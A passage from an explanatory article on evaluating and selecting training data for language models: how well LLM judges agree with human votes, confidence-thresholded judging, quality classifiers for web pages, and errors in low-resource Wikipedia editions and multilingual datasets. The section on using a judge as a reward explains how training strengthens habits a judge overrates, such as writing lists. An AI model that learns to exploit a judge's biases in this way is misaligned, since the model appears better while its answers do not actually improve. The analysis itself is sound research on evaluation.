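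Part of this may be noise in the votes, since people's differing tastes pull win rates towards 50%. The researchers also suggest that judges may use rules of thumb to recognise strong models. A judge that only recognised the stronger model and always chose its answer would rank models perfectly, but its verdicts would be no better than size labels. Such rules of thumb could partly explain GPT-4o's 80.5% agreement with the size labels of Geng and colleagues.

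Bias towards particular models had the opposite effect on rankings (r = −0.56). Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first. The judges' median rank for an older GPT-4 was 38th, while people ranked it 27th.

The human votes in *JuStRank* came from different prompts, so they could not be used to measure how often judges and people agreed on the same answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement at both levels on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. For single comparisons, they used *Cohen's κ*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally likely outcomes and no ties, a κ of 0.30 would mean agreement on 65% of comparisons.

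| Judge | Agreement on single comparisons (κ) | Agreement on the ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna (reasoning off) | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku each ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of models as people did, despite their low agreement on single comparisons. People had a clear preference in 23 of the pairs, and 25 of their verdicts were enough to recover it reliably in 22 of those. Because of bias, the other three judges failed to recover the human preference in between 6 and 16 of the 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts. For example, Opus and Sonnet ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people ranked it seventh.

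Each comparison had only one human vote, so some disagreements may come from the voter's mistake or unusual taste. Votes also measure preference rather than correctness, and larger models may put more weight on correctness than casual voters do. Han and Kim cite an analysis in which twelve judges compared the same answers. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time.

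### What a narrow win says about one prompt

Human votes have the same two levels. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many votes it takes to establish that one model is better. Let δ be the winner's margin over 50%. Near 50%, the standard error of a win rate from n votes is 1/(2√n). To detect the margin with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 3.24 standard errors, which gives

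n ≈ 2.63/δ²

| Overall win rate | Votes needed | Prompts where the voter prefers the other model |
|---|---|---|
| 51.4% | 12,700 | 48.6% |
| 55% | 1,050 | 45% |
| 60% | 263 | 40% |
| 82% | 26 | 18% |

Among the Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, the median win rate was 82%, but about one pair in six was within ten points of an even split. With a thousand votes, a developer can be confident that a model with a 55% win rate is better. If she then marked all its answers as chosen, voters would disagree with 45% of her labels, and collecting more votes would not lower that figure.

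Arena, the company behind the leaderboard, now uses a reward model to estimate a new model's score before enough people have voted. The reward model's rankings correlate with those from live votes at more than 0.98, and it picks the better of two models over 90% of the time when their scores differ by more than 10 points. On the usual scale for such scores, a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.4% (the first row of the table). The reward model can therefore be very good at picking the better of two models even when they are almost equally likely to give the better answer to any one prompt.

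A model's win rate also varies between prompts. On MT-Bench, a curated set of questions, Lee found a median variance between prompts of 0.066, or a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If a model won 55% of votes overall and its win rates across prompts followed a bell curve with this spread, most voters would prefer its rival on about 42% of prompts.

Even knowing which model wins on a prompt doesn't tell us which of two particular answers is better, because a model gives different answers each time. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, showed people five pairs of summaries of each of 100 news articles, with the same two models behind every pair. People consistently picked the same model only 46% of the time. The researchers propose first checking whether a prompt separates the models at all. They sample several answers from each model and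 measure how much more similar the more consistent model's answers are to each other, on average, than to the other model's answers. Preferences were more consistent on prompts where this difference was large.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

A developer can also decide verdict by verdict when to trust a judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, which they set with a small human-labelled sample:

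1. Collect about 500 comparisons with human labels, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance. With 20 disagreements in 200 comparisons, for example, the observed rate is 10% and the limit is about 13%.
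4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds the disagreement rate that the developer will tolerate.

With a tolerance of 15%, the method guarantees at least 85% agreement on accepted verdicts. The guarantee has a 10% chance of failing, because the labelled sample may be unrepresentative.

A judge's stated confidence is unreliable because judges overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead estimate confidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the probabilities it gives. For GPT-4, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement by more than half. Their method starts with a cheap judge, passes uncertain comparisons to stronger ones, and leaves a comparison undecided if no judge is confident enough.

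On Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the selective method accepted verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. People also found the undecided comparisons harder. They agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on those and 90.2% of the time on the accepted ones.

The guarantee still describes a group, because it covers the average of the accepted verdicts. A judge could satisfy it with 92% agreement on four fifths of them and 57% on the rest. This is plausible, because *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found that their reliability varied substantially with the property they were judging. A developer who cares about one subject needs a separate threshold for it, set using human labels for that subject.

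The method also relies on disagreement becoming rarer as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) argues that this may not hold in practice and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

Having a judge repeat a comparison is a weaker check. In Han and Kim's study, Flash-Lite gave the same verdict every time it judged a comparison again, but its agreement with human votes was only κ = 0.30. Changing how an answer is presented reveals more. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University in which rewriting answers as comprehensive lists often reversed GPT-4o's choice. If all models use lists equally often, this weakness may hardly affect their ranking, but it can still decide individual verdicts.

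### When each verdict trains the model

Training, like ranking, averages over many verdicts, so a judge's random errors mostly just weaken the signal. Consistent errors are more dangerous. A judge's bias toward lists may cancel out between models in a ranking, but in training it rewards the model for writing lists.

Using a judge as the reward in reinforcement learning also removes the differences between models that made it a good ranker. The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge compares them. Because all the answers come from one model, recognising strong models doesn't help, and the judge has to tell that model's good answers from its bad ones. A high τ on a leaderboard of 63 models is little evidence that it can.

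Training then favours whichever answers the judge overrates. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 3.9 points above average, but by Kelley's formula its quality is only about 0.8 points above average. The rest is the judge's error, and if the judge overrates a habit such as using lists, training will strengthen that habit.

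Optimising for a metric can also distort its rankings. Some translation systems generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest automatic quality score. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and said a human evaluation would replace it.

Accepting only confident verdicts helps when a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, but the confidence threshold's guarantee applies only to answers like those in the labelled sample. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when the judge evaluated answers from unfamiliar models, but none of those models had been trained on the judge's verdicts. A developer who uses a judge as a reward should therefore have people label pairs of the current model's answers, and repeat this as training changes those answers.

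## Selecting web pages that resemble a trusted source

A language model first learns to predict text from a collection of web pages, a stage called *pretraining*. The collection is far too large for a powerful model to grade every page, so developers use a *quality classifier*, a much smaller model that scores each page by how closely it resembles pages from a source they trust. OpenAI built one in 2020 for GPT-3, and many developers have since copied its design.

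*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how OpenAI selected pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

1. Take pages from trusted sources as positive examples. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in popular posts.
2. Take random pages from Common Crawl as negative examples.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words. It gives every page a score between 0 and 1.
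4. Score the pages in the archive and keep mostly those with high scores.

OpenAI let some low-scoring pages through by chance. A page stayed in the dataset if a random number exceeded 1 minus its score, so its chance of staying was

(2 − score)^(−α)

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. The developers of *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, copied this rule and set α to 3. A page with a score of 0.9 then had a 75% chance of staying, and a page with a score of 0 had a 12.5% chance. This setting kept 24% of all pages, while an α of 9 would have kept 6%.

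Other projects used a different trusted source. A table in *AboutMe* (2024) lists several, including RedPajama and LLaMA, whose developers used the pages that Wikipedia cites. *CCNet* (2019) describes a method without negative examples. Its developers trained a simple language model on each of 48 language editions of Wikipedia, some of them small and uneven, and scored web pages by how well the model for their language predicted their text.

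### What the score measures

The first two steps label pages by the reputation of their source. Every page from a trusted source counts as a good example and every random page as a bad one, whatever its quality. The classifier then scores each new page from its text, which makes the score look like a judgment of the page itself, but it only estimates how typical the page is of the trusted source.

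Let p_T(x) be how common pages like x are in the trusted source, and p_W(x) how common they are on the web. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the ideal classifier gives

score = p_T(x)/(p_T(x) + p_W(x))

so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio p_T(x)/p_W(x). DPO learns a ratio of the same kind when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one.

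Suppose political news makes up 8% of the trusted source and 1% of the web, while bicycle repair instructions make up 0.1% of the trusted source and 0.4% of the web. If the classifier distinguishes pages only by type, political news scores 0.89 and repair instructions score 0.2, so a false political news story ranks above correct repair instructions.

Good pages among the negative examples do surprisingly little harm. Suppose that a share g of random web pages are good, and that the trusted source is a fair sample of good pages. Let G(x) and B(x) be how common pages like x are among good and bad pages. Then

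p_T(x)/p_W(x) = G(x)/(g × G(x) + (1 − g) × B(x))

which rises whenever G(x)/B(x) rises. The ranking is the same as if someone had removed every good page from the negative examples. The positive examples cause more trouble, because no trusted source is a fair sample of good pages. A kind of good page that the source lacks will get a low score, and adding more pages from the same source will not change that.

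### Whose writing scored well

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description to find out what the filter excluded. Their version could tell trusted pages from random ones 91.7% of the time. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

Subject and style had large effects. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

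Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas also scored higher. Each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with one extra point, as was a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, all the school and area features explained 14% of the variance in schools' average scores. Robinson's warning applies here too, because the figures for wealth and education describe postcodes, not the students who wrote the articles. The filter would discard more writing from poorer areas, but it does not follow that poorer students within a school would score lower.

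Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other ideas of quality. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in their scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the share of articles above any given score differed by at most about two percentage points. The fact-checkers rated outlets, not individual articles, so some articles from unreliable outlets were presumably accurate, but a filter that recognised accuracy should still have scored the two groups differently.

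On 12,100 English-language exam essays, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate how good products are scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, perhaps because the second question invited personal stories. Among books, Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

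A classifier can reward style even if its training labels come from reading each page. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset, had a language model grade pages for educational value and trained a classifier to reproduce the grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested the effect of style by asking another language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing their information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5. With this classifier and two similar ones, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from clearly failing the usual threshold to passing it. These figures only approximate the effect of style, because some rewritten pages may have been clearer and the rewriting model may have added or lost information.

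The language model's grades were part of the problem. People who graded 100 pages with the same marking scheme gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

### Which source to imitate

A filter with strange preferences might still produce a better language model, which is what developers want. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a way to test this in *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the training recipe, so that models would differ only because of their data. They cleaned the pages with simple rules, removed duplicates, and trained classifiers on several sets of positive examples. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the 10% of pages that each classifier scored highest. The score below is an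 average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Positive examples | Score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 34.7 |

The forum in the first row is "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier trained on this forum and the instructions led to a score more than five points higher than the Wikipedia classifier did, though few people would trust the forum more than an encyclopaedia. A model of the same size scored 36.9 when trained on RefinedWeb, a public dataset made with simple cleaning rules and no classifier of this kind. The two datasets were not drawn from quite the same pages, but the Wikipedia classifier seems to have helped little, if at all.

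Another form of reputation is PageRank, a score based on links between pages. In tests with a smaller model, keeping only the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank lowered the result from 27.5 to 26.1, while the best classifier raised it to 30.2.

The effect of a stricter filter depends on its positive examples. When these were instructions and forum posts, keeping 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. But in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao found that aggressive filtering with a copy of GPT-3's filter could make a model worse at a wide range of tasks. He compared six settings of α, which controls the filter's strictness, and trained on 40 gigabytes of text each time. Gao suspects that the classifier's score is only a proxy for quality and that selecting too hard for it does damage, much as training a model against a judge strengthens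 whatever the judge overrates.

One alternative is to choose the classifier's positive examples by whether training on them improves a model. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of small models, starts from the hypothesis that data which passes this test will also make good positive examples.

Li and colleagues then tested the trusted sources themselves. They replaced a third of each web dataset with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The models in this test had 1.4 billion parameters.

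| Web dataset | Web pages only | One third from curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The best classifier produced the dataset DCLM-Baseline. Replacing some web pages with curated text from the same sources improved the three weaker datasets but lowered the score of DCLM-Baseline, the strongest, by 1.2 points. The effect of the curated text therefore depended on the web pages it replaced. The loss may partly reflect the choice of tasks, which mostly test language understanding and would not measure much of what a model learns from code. The researchers later added code and mathematics when they trained a larger model for general use.

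### The trusted source gets filtered too

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on web pages that classifiers had selected using various trusted sources. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on a test of school science questions. But their ability to predict the trusted text usually improved at first and then got worse, in some cases ending below that of a model trained on unfiltered pages. If the classifiers worked by finding pages like those of the trusted source, stricter filtering should have made the models better at predicting its text.

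This happens because the ratio p_T(x)/p_W(x) can be high either when a page is common in the trusted source or when it is rare on the web. The filter also keeps the surviving pages in the proportions in which they occur on the web, without matching the trusted source's mix of subjects. Another method, *importance sampling*, tries to match that mix. When the researchers used it with a general collection of instructions as the trusted source, their models predicted the trusted text better but answered fewer science questions correctly.

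The classifier is trained on labels that are the same for every page from the trusted source, but it gives those pages different scores. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one trusted collection into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The low-scoring pages resembled ordinary web text, and the researchers think they were probably worse. Training an existing model further on the top tenth of the collection improved its science score, while training it on the whole collection did not.

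The paper also reports that filtered web pages can outperform an unlimited supply of trusted text, by 53.8% to 50.1%. However, the trusted text in this experiment was itself the top 20% of web pages according to an earlier classifier, and the filtered pages were the top 1% according to a classifier trained on that 20%. The result therefore shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped, but not that filtered web pages would outperform an unlimited supply of encyclopaedia articles.

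### Estimating what each example does

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, tried to avoid any prior idea of quality. Their method estimates how much each example would help a model with chosen tasks:

1. Choose target tasks. The researchers used reading comprehension, trivia questions and predicting the last word of a passage.
2. Assume that each training example i changes the model's loss (its average error) on those tasks by a fixed amount θᵢ, so that the predicted loss for a training set is the sum of θᵢ over its examples.
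3. Estimate each θᵢ with four small models, by calculating how a training step on the example would affect the loss on the tasks.
4. Keep the examples with the lowest θᵢ, which are those that should reduce the loss most.

They applied this to 217 million pieces of text from C4 and compared it with two methods that select text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit. One was a classifier like GPT-3's, and the other, DSIR, matches the frequencies of words and short phrases. The models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the table averages their accuracy on fifteen benchmarks.

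| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen by estimated effect | 38.3% |
| Random | 36.3% |
| Classifier trained on reputed sources | 35.6% |
| DSIR matched to reputed sources | 35.2% |
| Random, with twice the computation | 38.3% |

Selecting by resemblance did no better than choosing at random, and perhaps slightly worse. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that it made the text cleaner but less varied. This agrees with the weak result for the Wikipedia classifier in *DataComp-LM*, where the successful classifier selected pages resembling instructions and forum posts. C4 had also already had some simple cleaning, so either method had less obvious rubbish to remove.

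Selecting text by its estimated effect improved results as much as doubling the computation, even though the selected text often looked poor. For reading comprehension, it included a sofa advertisement that posed a question and a dictionary entry that broke down into repetition. The classifier picked passages that read like Wikipedia, and a person inspecting individual examples would probably have done the same.

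The gains were largest on benchmarks similar to the target tasks. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 25.5% on one reading-comprehension test, but fell from 44.9% to 42.3% on a test of choosing sensible endings. The method also assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set, so two copies of a useful page would each get full credit, although the second adds little.

### From websites to pages

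Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used models that other people had already trained to measure the effect of data. Their method selects text from a website if models that predict the website's text well also tend to do well on a benchmark. This is literally ecological inference, because the method measures a relation for whole websites and then uses it to choose single pages.

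The researchers took 90 public models and 9,841 websites, and measured how well each model predicted a sample of each site's text. For website j, they calculated

γⱼ = sum over all pairs of models k and l of sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l))

where yₖ is model k's error on the benchmark, and rankⱼ(k) is its place when the models are in order from best to worst at predicting site j. The sign is +1 if model k made more errors than model l and −1 if it made fewer. A high γⱼ means that models which were worse at the benchmark were usually also worse at predicting the site. The method takes all the text from the site with the highest γ, then from the next, until it has enough. Finally, a classifier learns to tell pages on the selected sites from all other pages, and its scores decide which pages to keep.

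The justification rests on a *single-index model*:

y = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + noise)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are a model's losses on each website, the θs are unknown weights, and f can be any increasing function. The benchmark error therefore depends on the losses only through one weighted sum. If no weight is negative and a developer samples websites in proportion to the weights, lowering the training loss also lowers the expected benchmark error.

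The proof that γ ranks the websites in the same order as their weights assumes that a model's losses on different sites are unrelated, but a model that predicts one English news site well will usually predict another well too. The correlation also comes from observing finished models, and a strong model might predict a site well even if the site's text did not help make it strong.

Moving from sites to pages also requires assuming that pages on a site share the site's relation to the benchmark, or at least that the classifier picks up wording associated with that relation. This is similar to the constancy assumption in ecological regression. A forum with some expert discussions and many advertisements has only one γ, so its advertisements enter the classifier's training set as positive examples along with the discussions. Unlike the researchers who studied voting from precinct totals, Thrush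 and colleagues could test their inference by training new models on the selected pages.

They first trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and ranked the selection methods on eight benchmarks, four of which were translations of one test. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.75 for random pages and 4.5 for DSIR. The best classifier from *DataComp-LM* averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter, but 1.38 when the researchers also matched the language of the pages to each test by hand. Choosing pages with a classifier worked slightly better than taking whole sites.

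They then announced a second set of experiments in advance, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When selecting from raw web pages, their method beat the *DataComp-LM* classifier on that project's own 22 tasks, and its advantage grew with model size. When selecting from pages that had already been heavily filtered, it brought no benefit. This could have been predicted from the correlations, which ranged across websites from −0.07 to 0.32 on raw data but from 0.23 to 0.33 on filtered data, with nearly all above 0.29. Filtering had made the websites so alike that a page's website was little help in judging its value, just as a model's reputation is less useful when the pool contains only good models.

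### Filtering with more computation

The experiments so far had more web pages than they could use, so discarding most of them did no harm. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filtering when computation is plentiful and data is scarce. They drew a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Three simple rules, which kept only English pages, pages with little repetition, or pages with common English words, left 28%, 45% and 50% of the tokens respectively. The full set of RefinedWeb rules left 13%, and the DCLM-Baseline method, which adds the quality classifier, left 2.1%.

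They trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text many times if necessary, to find the best result each version could produce, however much compute it took. They mainly measured how well a model predicted three other datasets: cleaned web pages, educational pages and text written by a language model.

At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered data seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on data from the four looser filters. At 330 million or more, models trained on the unfiltered data did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and the best result came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered data. The DCLM-Baseline version contained only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, but the unfiltered data still produced better results when the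 researchers increased that version to 100 million tokens.

Adding scrambled text to the training data did little lasting harm. The researchers shuffled the words within extra web pages and mixed these pages into the unfiltered data. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the real text eight to one. In that case, it was still improving when training stopped. Shuffled pages may help because they still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

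Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can learn good and bad text separately, without one interfering with the other. OpenChat's student did something similar using tags that identified which model had written each answer, but here the model has to recognise the kind of page from the text itself. This explanation fits the finding that shuffled pages improved predictions over whole documents but not predictions of a document's first word, when the model has no earlier text from which to recognise the kind of document.

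False statements are different, because they can look just like true ones. The paper gives a formula for when filtering helps with a question that has one right answer. Let P be the share of relevant training text that gives the right answer, and let q be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong text divided by the rate at which it keeps right text. In a simplified model, filtering reduces the loss on that question by

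−ln(P + (1 − P) × q)

If P is 0.5 and the filter keeps wrong text half as often as right text, the loss falls by 0.29. If P is already 0.9, it falls by only 0.05. If the filter keeps wrong and right text equally often (q = 1), filtering changes nothing. GPT-3's filter may have been close to this case, since it gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores. In a brief check of Common Crawl pages related to exam questions, a language model found an average of 2.0 pages per astronomy question that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. The other three subjects had similar or lower shares of contradicting pages, but four subjects are a small sample of the topics on which web pages can be wrong.

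The computation needed for unfiltered data to outperform filtered data grows quickly with the size of the dataset. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million unfiltered tokens to beat RefinedWeb's filter, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these trends, the researchers project that training on all 240 trillion unfiltered tokens would beat training on the filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs and ten times a forecast for 2030.

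The projection extends results from 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger, and it compares raw data only with data filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, not with data selected by a quality classifier. The experiments also left out later training stages and used pages from before 2023, when the web contained much less text written by language models. Filtering clearly still helps when less computation is available. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on the same amount of random web text.

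### Quality for a dataset and a budget

These results are easier to reconcile if a page's value for training is the difference it makes to a particular model, given the rest of the dataset and the amount of computation. The same accurate, clear encyclopaedia article can improve one dataset and weaken another if it replaces something more useful.

Suppose reading an excellent page for the first time improves a model by 10 units, and further readings add 7, 5 and 3. A mediocre page adds 4 the first time. A developer whose training budget covers three readings of every excellent page gains most by discarding all the mediocre ones. With a larger budget, the next reading of an excellent page would add only 3, so the mediocre pages become worth including. Heavy filtering leaves fewer excellent pages, so a developer reaches that point with a smaller budget. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025),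 in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, warn that the limited size of heavily filtered datasets will become a practical constraint as budgets grow. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

This also explains why *DataComp-LM* could not have detected the reversal that Mohri and colleagues found. Its experiments cover five scales, and ten datasets ranked in closely matching order at the smaller scales and at a larger one. But at every scale, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model is trained on, so a developer can discard 98% of it without repeating a page. A small experiment is a good guide to a large one only if both have the same ratio of data to computation.

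Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of quality that applies only to whole datasets. One dataset is *better conditioned* than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second. This can happen in practice because some data is easier to learn from. With perfect training and enough data it could hardly happen, since a model should predict a kind of text best when trained on that text.

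They tested the definition on mixtures of normal and scrambled documents. Models trained on less scrambled mixtures usually predicted the more scrambled ones better than models trained on those mixtures did, except when the training data contained only normal documents. This pattern did not appear among datasets that a quality classifier had filtered with different degrees of strictness. They conclude that the classifier's score reflects style and subject more than quality as they define it. Even for the scrambled documents, the advantage of cleaner data held over a narrower range of mixtures as training got longer.

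## Wikipedia in languages with few editors

Wikipedia is a trusted source for many quality classifiers, and developers also train models on it directly. It is free to download, exists in more than 340 languages, and has a good reputation because volunteers check and correct one another's articles. But each language edition depends on its own volunteers, and in 2023 the Greenlandic edition had 12 active users. A developer who trusts all of Wikipedia because the English edition is good is assuming that hundreds of other editions are also reliable, which they may not be.

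Teach You Backwards' *Why Wikipedia Cannot Solve NMT* (neural machine translation) explains that open editing works very well for languages with many eager volunteers. In many other languages, few people monitor the content, so some articles promote their authors' agendas, and nobody controls the quality of the language. An error stays until someone who can recognise it reads the page.

### The Scots edition

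Scots is a close relative of English. In August 2020, the Reddit user Ultach revealed that one person who did not speak Scots had written around 20,000 articles in the Scots Wikipedia, about a third of the total. Paul's *US Teenager Left ‘Devastated’ After Scots Wikipedia Translation* gives a count of about 27,000. Most of the articles were English with Scottish-looking spellings and ignored Scots grammar and vocabulary. The writer had started at 12 and become an administrator, according to Neatorama's *The Scots Wikipedia was Mainly Written by a Teenager Who Doesn't Speak Scots* (2020).

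By 2014 a Wikipedia editor had already proposed closing the edition, believing it to be a practical joke. But few Scots speakers were checking the articles, and the author whose work most needed checking was an administrator. After the affair became news, Scots speakers and editors from other editions reviewed the articles and deleted most of this author's. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. Copies that developers downloaded before the clean-up still contain the deleted text.

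### Editions that software wrote

Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about 20 million speakers. Its Wikipedia is the second largest, with 6.1 million articles but only about 245 active users. Bots, mainly Lsjbot, wrote nearly all the articles. Lsjbot's Swedish developer is not fluent in Cebuano. In 2015, 96% of the articles were about living things and 3% were about places. Many of the bot-written articles contain errors of grammar or fact, and the site has too few editors to correct them.

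In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cleaned every edition except the English one with filters that developers normally use on raw web pages.

| What the filter removed | Share of articles | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Characters from a script that the language does not use | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Articles identical to another article | 1% | 0.16% |
| Articles nearly identical to another article | 28.33% | 8.18% |

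The filter for near-duplicates removed 80% of the Cebuano articles, 58% of the Vietnamese, 47% of the Swedish and 35% of the Dutch. The filter for identical articles removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's articles, and many of those contained only the word for "reference".

An edition's size was a poor guide to how much of it survived. The researchers sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text and how many articles remained. The top tier included 113 editions in languages with very little data, while Cebuano fell into the bottom tier. A developer who dropped small editions would lose many of the cleanest ones.

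Tatariya and colleagues tested whether the removed text had been useful by training small models in 50 languages on the full and the filtered editions, then measuring how well they could identify the topic of a text. Most scores changed by less than five points. The Cebuano model improved from 39% to 51%, although filtering had removed most of the articles from its training data.

A third set of models was trained on randomly chosen articles, with the same amount of data as the filtered editions. These models did much worse, which suggests that the filters had removed the least useful articles. But the gap is suspiciously wide. In the top tier, where filtering removed the least, they should have done nearly as well as the models trained on the full editions, yet they averaged 51% against 61%, so something else may have differed between the training runs.

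The researchers also adapted XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, to languages it had not seen. On a reading test with four options per question, XLM-R averaged 25% after training on the full editions, no better than guessing, and 30% after training on the filtered ones. When they trained a new model on 100 languages at once, filtering made almost no difference.

These filters check for foreign scripts and repetition, so they cannot detect wrong text that is varied and in the right alphabet. They put the Scots edition in the top tier. Editors had already deleted many of the bad Scots articles by then, but the filters also put the Greenlandic edition in the top tier, and it later closed because of its poor machine translations.

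### Reading a hundred lines per language

People can find faults that filters miss. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check five large multilingual datasets. The team drew up to 100 random lines per language from each dataset, focusing on the languages with the least text, and one volunteer judged each line. A line counted as correct if it was in the right language and, in datasets of translated sentences, if the two sentences matched. The team told volunteers to be lenient, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on quality than to an average estimate.

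| Dataset | Correct, counting every language equally | Correct, weighting languages by size | Languages less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translations) | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| OSCAR (single-language text) | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 (single-language text) | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |

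The second column of figures covers lines drawn from the whole dataset. It looks good for mC4 because more than 63% of the lines come from the eight largest languages, and nearly all the lines in each of those are correct. Developers had also tested the datasets mostly on large languages, so they were unlikely to notice that 15 of the 205 samples contained no correct lines.

WikiMatrix consists of sentence pairs taken from different language editions of Wikipedia. Software paired sentences that seemed to be translations of each other, but about two thirds of the pairs did not match. In one pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and the Dutch sentence names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences are good, but a translation system that learns from the pair learns a wrong translation. Wikipedia's reputation is based on its articles,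 so it is not evidence that a dataset built from them is reliable.

### How finely to divide a source

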